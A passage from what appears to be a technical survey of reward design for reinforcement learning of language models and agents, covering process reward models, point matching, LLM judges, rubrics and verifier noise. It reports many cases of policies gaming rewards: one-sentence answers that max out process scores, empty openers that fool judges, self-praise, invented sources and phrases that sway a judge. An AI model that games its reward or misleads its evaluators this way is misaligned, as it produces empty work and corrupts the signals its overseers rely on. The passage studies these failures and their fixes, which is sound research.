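and the change in V across a step estimates what the step contributed. If 8 of 16 continuations succeed before the agent edits a file and 2 of 16 succeed afterwards, the edit cost about 0.375. The estimate is rough, since 16 continuations with an even chance of success give a standard error of 0.125. It is also expensive, because valuing all 20 steps of one attempt this way takes more than 300 extra runs.

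*VinePPO* (2024) applies the idea to mathematics, where the program can return to any point in a solution by feeding the partial text back to the model. The method did better than standard PPO, whose value network was barely better than chance at ranking candidate steps. To return to an earlier point in an agent's task, the program also has to restore the files, the database and every open page, and some actions, such as emailing a real customer, can't be undone.

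A *process reward model* avoids running continuations during training. In Math-Shepherd, an early example that Zhang describes, a program samples continuations from each step of many solutions and labels the step correct if enough continuations reach the right answer. A model then learns to predict these labels, so it can score a new step without new continuations. For agents, each continuation means running the environment again, so AgentPRM learns the value of a step from the estimated value of the next one. According to Zhang, AgentPRM reported eight times the sample efficiency of labelling by continuation.

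An ordinary language model can also score progress without special training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so that two attempts rarely tie. Using the result as an extra reward made training about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on simulated robot tasks, but only about 1.1 times as sample-efficient on mathematics problems with GRPO.

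### How step rewards go wrong

All these scores estimate progress, and the policy can learn to raise them without making progress. Partial credit is the simplest case. Suppose a task has five checkpoints worth 0.2 each. One route always reaches four of them and then hits a dead end, so it scores 0.8. Another reaches the goal 60% of the time and otherwise scores nothing, so it averages 0.6. Training then favours the first route, even though it never reaches the goal.

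Even without training, agents can raise a process reward while their results get worse. *GRACE-DS* (2026) prompted data-science agents to maximise a reward for their working process. That reward rose by at most 0.014, while the quality of their results on hidden tests fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

A policy can also repeat whatever earns the reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and got extra reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training, it wrote the same critique over and over. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, until the developers instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

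Adding up step scores encourages such padding, because each extra step with a positive score raises the total. PURE, a method in Zhang's survey, values a state by the worst step still to come, so that good steps can't make up for a bad one. But *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates in an experiment that taking the minimum has its own weakness.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. One of the two process reward models they tried, from the Qwen team, looks for wrong steps, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step in the solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with a single sentence that contains no mistake: "Alright, let's solve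 this problem step by step."

The other process reward model, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its score after the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never got above 3% to 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems rephrased with the mathematics unchanged:

- Solutions from the original model scored 0.246 on average.
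- Solutions from the trained model scored 0.641.
- The trained model's solutions scored 0.472 after rephrasing.

So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from wording. The other 57% remained after the rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that this is poor evidence of better reasoning.

The experiment shows that the reward can approach its maximum while the policy learns nothing useful. It doesn't show that an outcome reward would have done better, because a model this small would struggle with AIME problems under any reward. Testing the process reward model beforehand might not have revealed the weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores from the Qwen model and a larger Skywork model mostly changed by less than 0.1.

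### Consulting the model only when every attempt fails

Agrawal and colleagues compared a process reward model with an outcome reward on easier mathematics. They multiplied the step scores from the Qwen process reward model into a single reward for each solution, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on that reward alone. It scored 31.16% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while the same model trained with GRPO on whether the answer was correct scored 71.11%. On MATH-500, a harder set, the scores were 14.20% and 39.80%. A 7-billion-parameter model did almost equally well on GSM8K with either reward, scoring 92.00% with the process reward and 92.33% with the outcome reward.

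Their remedy, VeriGate, keeps the outcome reward in charge. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training proceeds as in GRPO. If every answer is right, nothing happens. Only when every answer is wrong does the program turn to the process reward model. It then gives each step j of attempt i the sum of the scores from that step to the end,

cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + (score of the last step)

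and the step's advantage is

Aᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ − mean(c)) / std(c)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all steps in the group.

Suppose two failed attempts have step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, 0.2, 0.1. The sums are 2.4, 1.5, 0.7 and 1.2, 0.3, 0.1, which give these advantages:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | +1.76 | +0.60 | −0.43 |
| Second attempt | +0.21 | −0.94 | −1.20 |

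Both attempts open with a step that scores 0.9, but the first attempt's opening step gets far more credit because good steps follow it. These sums also favor early steps and longer attempts, whatever their quality. The last step of the first attempt, for example, gets a negative advantage despite its decent score of 0.7, because nothing comes after it.

Because the formula subtracts the group's mean, a trick that raises every sum in the group by the same amount has no effect on the result, but one used in only some attempts can still give those attempts an advantage.

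VeriGate scored 72.10% on GSM8K and 41.60% on MATH-500 with the smaller model. Agrawal and colleagues report an average gain over GRPO of about 20%, but this is an average of relative gains on six benchmarks. Most of it comes from one benchmark, where the score rose from 15.10% to 27.71%. The gains on the others were between zero and three points. The condition on when to use the process reward model matters more than the formula. Adding the same condition to the crude product of scores raised its GSM8K score from 31.16% to 71.00%. Agrawal and colleagues tested VeriGate only on mathematics, so its value for agents with tools is unknown.

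### Progressive point matching

In September 2026, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, proposed measuring progress against a reference solution. They list the intermediate results that the solution reaches, such as a lemma in a proof, and call them reasoning points. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The policy attempts the task without seeing the reference.
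2. The program splits the attempt into segments, either at turns or into chunks of equal length.
3. After each segment, a program or a judge counts the reference points reached so far, φ(s).
4. The segment's reward is the increase in the count, φ(s′) − φ(s).
5. The optimiser turns these rewards into a separate advantage for each segment.

Each point counts once, so reaching it again earns nothing. The policy doesn't have to follow the reference. If it reaches a later point by another route, all the earlier points count as reached too, so the right final answer earns full credit. Without this rule, an attempt that went straight to the right answer would get credit for only one point, less than an attempt that followed the reference almost to the end and then failed.

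The rewards in an attempt add up to the final count, which reaches its maximum n only if the attempt reaches the answer. So if some policy can reach the answer every time, the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward. But if no policy can do better than 60% in the earlier example with the dead end, the dead end still earns more reward. Point matching lets a failed attempt keep its partial credit, which potential-based shaping would take back, so the model can learn something even when every attempt fails.

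Fu and colleagues also calculate how the difficulty grows with the number of steps. If a task needs n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the outcome reward is 1 with probability q = pⁿ. Its mean is q and its standard deviation is close to √q when q is small, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about √q, or p^(n/2). The number of attempts needed to average out the noise therefore grows as 1/pⁿ. With rewards for each turn, the ratio can improve as the task gets longer, growing as √n in the best case, when the sub-problems are independent.

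They tested this on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems of any length. The table gives the success rates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model after the same amount of training. In the process reward row, a Gemini model judged whether each segment was logically consistent, without a reference:

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
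| Outcome | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Process (logical consistency) | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Point matching, one total per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The outcome reward did slightly better than point matching by segment on the short problems. On the longer ones, the model learned almost nothing from the outcome reward, but point matching still worked.

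Results on real mathematics were less clear. On held-out problems, point matching scored 45.9% against 44.1% for GRPO, but on the 2025 AIME it scored 53.5% against 56.0%. It did better on problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had never solved in 16 tries, beating the strongest alternative, which gives the policy the beginning of the reference solution. But the policy trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens learned to guess early and did worse than one trained with a limit of 4,000. The policy with the shorter limit could not finish, so it earned reward only for intermediate points.

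Point matching needs a reference solution for every task. Except on puzzles that a program can check, it also needs a judge that recognises the points. Fu and colleagues tested their judge by giving the policy longer and longer portions of the reference. If the judge is accurate, the policy's success rate should rise in line with the number of points the judge counts. They haven't yet tried the method on coding agents or other long work with tools.

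### When to stay with outcome reward

A developer should keep the outcome reward as long as many groups of attempts contain both successes and failures and the success rate on held-out tasks keeps rising. On GSM-Infinite, the outcome reward worked from a starting success rate of 13% but not from 6%. This result comes from one small model on one kind of problem, so a short trial run is a better guide than a fixed threshold. Where states repeat, comparing actions from the same state is a safe addition because it uses only the rewards the task already gives.

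If the trial stalls because every attempt fails in most groups, the developer should first try easier tasks or larger groups, and then add checkpoints that a program can read from the environment, rewarding each one only once. The next option is point matching, if good reference solutions exist. A process reward model should be the last option, used only for groups in which every attempt fails. If the scores it gives rise while the success rate stays flat, the developer should stop the run.

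## Scoring outcomes that no program can check

Agents also write market reports, summarise research and give medical advice. This work has no answer key or test suite, and two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common. A training run can produce millions of answers, so a model has to judge most of them. It can predict which answer people would prefer, compare an answer with a reference, or score it against a list of criteria.

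### Learning a reward from comparisons

A preference reward model, as described earlier, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and its score then serves as the reward. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))/β))

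where R is the score and β sets how noisy the choices are. With β = 1, equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can exploit the errors in such a score. They avoided paying for human labels by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the smaller models. The small models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, following

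gold score = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point) and the constants a and b depend on the reward model. The peak comes at log d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A penalty for drifting from the original policy had about the same effect as stopping early.

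Aouad and colleagues add that the number of comparisons, M, limits how much a policy can really improve. In their model, the gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, and experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this closely. Increasing the comparisons from ten thousand to a hundred million doubles log M, so it raises the limit by only about 41%. Training far past that limit gains nothing and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, so DeepSeek-AI's choice to use preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage looks sensible.

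A preference score also comes without an explanation. If annotators preferred longer answers, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and nothing in its output shows this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites reward models' tendency to rely on length and formatting as one reason to look for a more explicit reward.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

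A judge can instead compare the policy's answer with a reference, as the model verifiers for mathematics do. For longer work, the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, and the training program rescales it to between 0 and 1.

Giving the judge a reference makes a large difference. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria physicians wrote, and tested it on 1,000 others. The trained model scored 23.9% when the judge gave marks from 1 to 10 without a reference, and 31.7% when the judge had one. The reference probably helped because the judge no longer had to know the medicine itself. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that judges struggle to assess correctness without a reference when they can't answer the question themselves.

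But a reference shows only one good answer. If the reference memo recommends closing a shop, a well-argued memo for keeping it open will look wrong beside it. Grading against a reference suits questions where the facts determine most of the answer.

Even with a reference, some judges approve answers that contain nothing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers like "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. They then tested ten such responses on several judges. These are the percentages that each judge accepted on questions from a range of subjects:

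| Judge | Blank space | Colon | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8 | 77.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7 | 49.2 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8 | 15.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4 | 4.7 | 28.9 |
| o1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. The differences between judges matter more than the individual rates, because nobody could have predicted them from the judges' size or reputation. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted empty answers far more often than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

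Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a good deal. The most effective fix was to train the judge on examples of the problem. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model answers to their first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90). Gupta and Joshi note that the fix has only been tested offline, so a policy in training might still find other phrases that fool the judge. A developer can at least have a program reject empty answers before they reach the judge.

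### Marking against a rubric

A *rubric* lists weighted criteria, and the judge marks each one as met or unmet. Suppose a small company asks an agent for a briefing on whether to move to a four-day week. The rubric might be:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives a recommendation that fits the company's staffing and opening hours | 5 |
| Names a source for its estimate of the effect on output | 3 |
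| States what evidence would change the recommendation | 2 |
| Cites a source that does not exist | −4 |

The program adds the weights of the criteria that hold and divides by the sum of the positive weights, which is 10. An answer that meets the first two criteria but invents its source gets (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4. If the judge misses the invented source, the answer gets 8/10 = 0.8.

This gap can let a dishonest agent score higher than an honest one. An agent that finds no source and leaves the estimate unsupported scores 5/10, or 0.5. If the judge catches an invented source with probability c, inventing one scores 0.8 − 0.4c on average, which exceeds 0.5 when c is below 75%. Doubling the penalty from 4 points to 8 would lower that threshold to 37.5%. A designer who can't improve the judge can therefore set a penalty that makes up for the invented sources it misses, but only after measuring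 how often it misses them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that scores the same answer differently. It gives credit for every fault the answer avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The answer gets 8/14 ≈ 0.57 if the judge catches the invention and 12/14 ≈ 0.86 if it doesn't. This rule keeps the reward between 0 and 1, which helps when comparing tasks. It doesn't change the advantages within a GRPO group, because every score in the group is shifted and rescaled in the same way.

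Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics. Given each question and a reference answer, the model produced 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. The researchers phrased pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so a response earned credit for avoiding one. They instructed the model to write criteria that draw on expert knowledge, cover common mistakes as well as merits, rank facts above style, and make sense individually.

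One of their medical examples shows why the last requirement matters. A patient has severe acidosis. The textbook formula gives a sodium bicarbonate dose of 780 mEq, but safe practice is to start with about 150 mEq. The rubric gives five points for applying the formula, five for recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and four for explaining why the first dose should be partial. A judge with little medical knowledge can score all three because the rubric itself contains the right number.

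They tried two ways of producing the total. Either a program added up the weights, or the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark. The single mark did slightly better overall, and the HealthBench comparison used it:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with reference | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
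| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

The rubrics written without reference answers did barely better than plain scoring against a reference answer, so most of the value seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answers. A model can turn that knowledge into criteria about as well as a physician can. Using one generic rubric for every question also did worse than using a separate rubric for each.

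The exact weights mattered less than one might expect. In a separate test, the full rubrics scored 37.2%, and removing the importance labels gave 38.8%. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference, perhaps because the model could not predict which mistakes the policy would make. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. For a designer with limited time, missing criteria deserve more attention than the choice between weights of 3 and 4. Penalties are an exception, as the invented source shows.

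In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both during training and in the final evaluation. This is a serious weakness in the results, because part of the gain could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

### Checking the judge against experts

To find out how well a judge applies a rubric, a developer can have two experts independently mark the same sample of answers on each criterion. If the experts disagree, the criterion is probably vague and needs rewriting. If they agree and the judge differs, the judge is wrong. To check the weights, the developer can ask the experts to rank whole answers and see whether the rubric's totals produce the same order.

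Gunjal and colleagues used a test that needs fewer expert hours. They took answers that medical practitioners had approved, altered a copy of each to make it worse, and counted how often a judge scored the original higher. Judges of every size did better with a rubric than without one, and small judges gained the most.

Overall agreement can hide a bias towards accepting or rejecting. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with the majority verdict of three leading models on thousands of criteria. These are percentages of all verdicts:

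| Judge | Subject | Agrees | Wrongly credits | Wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The weaker judges err mostly by giving undeserved credit, which is the dangerous kind of error in a reward. The three leading models are also only a substitute for experts. Each matched human graders with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 80%, in the range of human graders' agreement with one another.

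People still have to score some work directly. For a new kind of task, experts have to mark some answers before a developer can calibrate a judge against their marks. Some qualities, such as whether a story is moving, can't be written down as criteria, so the best a developer can do is collect people's choices between pairs of answers. People should also read the highest-scoring answers wherever accepting a wrong one could hurt someone, as with drug doses, and rule on cases where judges disagree or where no judge could do the task itself. Even these scores can be wrong, because people reward what they can see, as they did with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

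### Judge errors

A judge error occurs when the rubric is sound and the judge applies it wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues isolated these errors by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of the policy's newly credited criteria that three leading models all rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the policy had not done most of what it was newly getting credit for. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The true shares may be higher, because a credit counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost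 a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at its last checkpoint. Each setting had only one training run.

The more than 53,000 wrong credits fell into three patterns of similar size. The judge credited a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of the parts, credited a statement that the answer merely implied, or accepted a related but different claim. The strong judge made the same mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often. Better-worded criteria should therefore help with any judge. A criterion like "names a source and gives its date" should be split in two, and a criterion that requires a warning should say that the answer must state the warning outright.

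Judges also have preferences that aren't in any rubric. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists the best-known ones, which are for answers in a particular position, longer answers and the judge's own writing. Position bias is easy to correct. Kwok and colleagues place every attempt once in the first slot and once in the second, so the bias cancels on average. Biases toward length and style are harder to correct because the policy controls how long its answers are and how they are written.

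Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a policy finds such a taste by planting one. They added 0.5 to the ordinary judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen habit, such as praising itself, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the total. Because they recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to chase the bonus. It did so in six of eight runs:

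| Task | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A fixed output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

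The odds ratio compares how common the habit was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the habit was rarer in good answers. Within each task, the policy found the bonus sooner when the ratio was higher. This may be because ordinary training was already reinforcing the good answers and the habit along with them. In the two runs without hacking, the habit was probably too rare for the policy to find by chance. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear, so a short trial run can make a biased judge look safe.

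The original model scored 42.8% on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4%, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1%. But on Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers to general requests, some of the hacked policies lost very little. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model rewarded the same habits. Real biases are smaller and harder to isolate than a planted bonus of 0.5, so the step counts can't be used to predict other runs.

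### Rubric errors

A rubric error occurs when the judge marks every criterion correctly but a worse answer still gets a higher total. The briefing rubric above has this fault because no criterion covers relevance or length, so a forty-page answer full of irrelevant statistics could earn 1.0.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same fault in their medical rubrics. They had the three leading models compare answers from the policy trained with the strong judge against those from the original, untrained model. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original in completeness, but 2.91 lower in conciseness, 1.10 lower in relevance, 0.85 lower in factual correctness and 1.02 lower in overall quality.

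The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something unwanted was absent. During training, the policy's answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is only correlational, and the judges who worked without a rubric also have biases. But judges tend to favour long answers, so a preference for the shorter originals is more convincing than a preference for the longer answers would have been.

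To fix this, the designer has to change the rubric, for example by adding penalties for false or irrelevant claims, because a better judge would only apply the same criteria more accurately. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing such defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to cater to any one criterion but can't supply a missing one. An incomplete rubric is still better than one that rewards the opposite of what the designer wants. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, removing criteria lowered a policy's score gradually, while reversing them cut it from 23.4 to 2.9.

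If reward keeps rising while the work gets worse, a developer can check whether the judge, the rubric or both are at fault. Experts first score recent answers with the existing rubric. If their totals are well below the judge's, the judge is at fault. If the totals match, but experts who compare whole answers without the rubric prefer the older policy's answers, the rubric is at fault.

### What helps, and with which error

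Using a stronger judge is the obvious remedy, and good evidence supports it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the loss in overall quality was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. The remaining loss is what one would expect from a faulty rubric.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict bring a new problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size. With reasoning judges, the policies learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger model used to evaluate them. They won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons on a version of Arena-Hard, so a developer looking only at the evaluation would have thought the training had succeeded.

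Splitting one verdict into a checklist of yes-or-no questions reduces noise. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a judge's errors on the K questions are independent, the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Using only checklist rewards, it improved a model's score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, by up to 11.1 points. Kwok and colleagues found that judging by three criteria raised a judge's accuracy on pairs of coding attempts from about 76% to 78.3%, and that repeating each evaluation 16 times helped about as much.

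A drawback of checklists is that they give partial credit. Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for three bullet points that mention Paris but avoid the word "travel". An answer that breaks one of these three rules still earns 2/3. If failing one criterion ruins the answer, that criterion should be a gate that the answer must pass to earn any credit. Checklists also don't make it safe for a policy to judge its own work. When Dash and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge, it learned to approve nearly everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

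Panels of judges disappoint because their members make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. Under the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of about 0.44 reduces nine judges to two, and at that level even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.3. *Judging the Judges* (2026) likewise warns that combining judges reduces the quirks of each one but keeps the biases they share. It adds that discarding attempts on which the judges disagree may throw away the cases where a single judge spotted a safety problem. According to *Blind Spots Travel*, a doubt that the judges share turns into the trained model's refusal to answer, and a jury doesn't prevent this.

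A judge that can run tools can check an answer against information from outside it. In the briefing example, a judge with a search engine could look up the cited source, which might lift its detection rate above the 75% needed to keep invention from raising the expected reward. There is little evidence from training yet. In a mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were right. Using its verdicts as weights in a vote between answers still improved training, while using them to discard answers made it worse. A tool's result is therefore safer as one piece of evidence than as a veto, unless the check is exact, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in the cited document, which a program can check without a judge.

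The same reasoning supports adding rule-based rewards wherever a program can check part of the work. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which checkable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses such a mix to train a model that simulates an agent's environment by predicting, for example, what a terminal will print after a command. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, and the average is converted to a score between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The two scores are weighted 9 to 1.

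The policy still added phrases to its predictions that could sway the judge, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which a real terminal would not print. In response, the Qwen Team made the rule-based part of the reward ignore such phrases and required the judge to compare predictable content exactly with the true output. They also had the program remove the policy's reasoning before passing the prediction to the judge.

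A tenth of the reward gives the program's check little weight against the judge's score. If the two signals are averaged for a single prediction, a prediction that gets full marks from the judge but fails the check still earns 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. Under a method like GRPO, the check has more influence when the judge gives every attempt in a group nearly the same score, because the check then accounts for most of the difference between attempts. When the judge's scores vary widely, a policy can make up for a failed check with a high score from the judge. A designer who cannot accept that should make the check a gate.

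## How verifier errors change what is learned

How much the mistakes of matchers, tests and judges harm the policy depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### When the errors are random

Suppose first that the errors are random, so that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the attempt is right or wrong. Let f be the rate of false positives among wrong attempts and m the rate of false negatives among right ones. A wrong attempt then earns f on average, and a right one earns 1 − m. If c is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

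expected reward = f + Jc, where J = 1 − f − m

Gupta and Joshi point out that f disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, because every attempt gets f. This leaves only J, the factor by which verifier errors scale the reward gap between right and wrong attempts. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong attempts more often.

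A verifier with a 10% false positive rate and a 15% false negative rate has J = 0.75. If the policy solves a task 20% of the time, then 200 of 1,000 attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 170 of them along with 80 of the 800 wrong ones. So 80 of the 250 accepted attempts, or 32%, are wrong. If the policy solves the task only 2% of the time, J is still 0.75, but the verifier accepts 17 right attempts and 98 wrong ones, so 85% of the accepted attempts are wrong.

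Training can still work, because the verifier rewards any particular mistake only 10% of the time and a correct solution 85% of the time. But training on hard tasks becomes noisy. At a 2% success rate, about six in seven groups of eight attempts contain no correct one. With a perfect verifier, those groups would produce no update. This verifier accepts at least one wrong attempt in 57% of them, and the update then reinforces a mistake. These updates mostly cancel out because the accepted mistake differs each time, but they slow training down.

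Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the probability b of a wrong attempt changes at the rate

db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether mistakes die out or take over. Its size affects only the speed. Halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

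To test how verifier errors affect learning, one study trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and reversed the tests' pass/fail results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
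| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as the theory predicts. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the runs don't show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one. In the two runs with J = 0.3, false positives harmed learning more than false negatives did, although the theory predicts the opposite order late in training. One possible reason is that GRPO gives each accepted attempt more weight when the verifier accepts few, and in the run without false positives every accepted attempt was correct.

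With the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, the noisy run can't catch up. It settles where the effect of the reward balances that of the penalty, and a smaller J weakens the effect of the reward. In experiments cited by Gupta and Joshi that used such a penalty and a fixed training budget, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may have come from leaving out clipping.

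The best-known evidence that noise does little harm comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which reversed the reward for every attempt at 40% of the questions, making J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, the Qwen model learned nothing. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

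The distribution of the flips also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups did little damage, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because a group of eight failures still has identical rewards after all of them flip, so it still produces no update. Flipping one reward in that group makes one failure look like a rare success, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65.

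### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

Real verifiers seldom make mistakes at random. A faulty test, for example, passes the same wrong program every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error *systematic* if it depends on something in the task or the attempt, such as a format or a keyword. The policy can learn to avoid systematic false negatives or to trigger systematic false positives. A false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

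They planted such errors in a verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. Each row of the table below is a separate run, scored on new problems with a perfect check:

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
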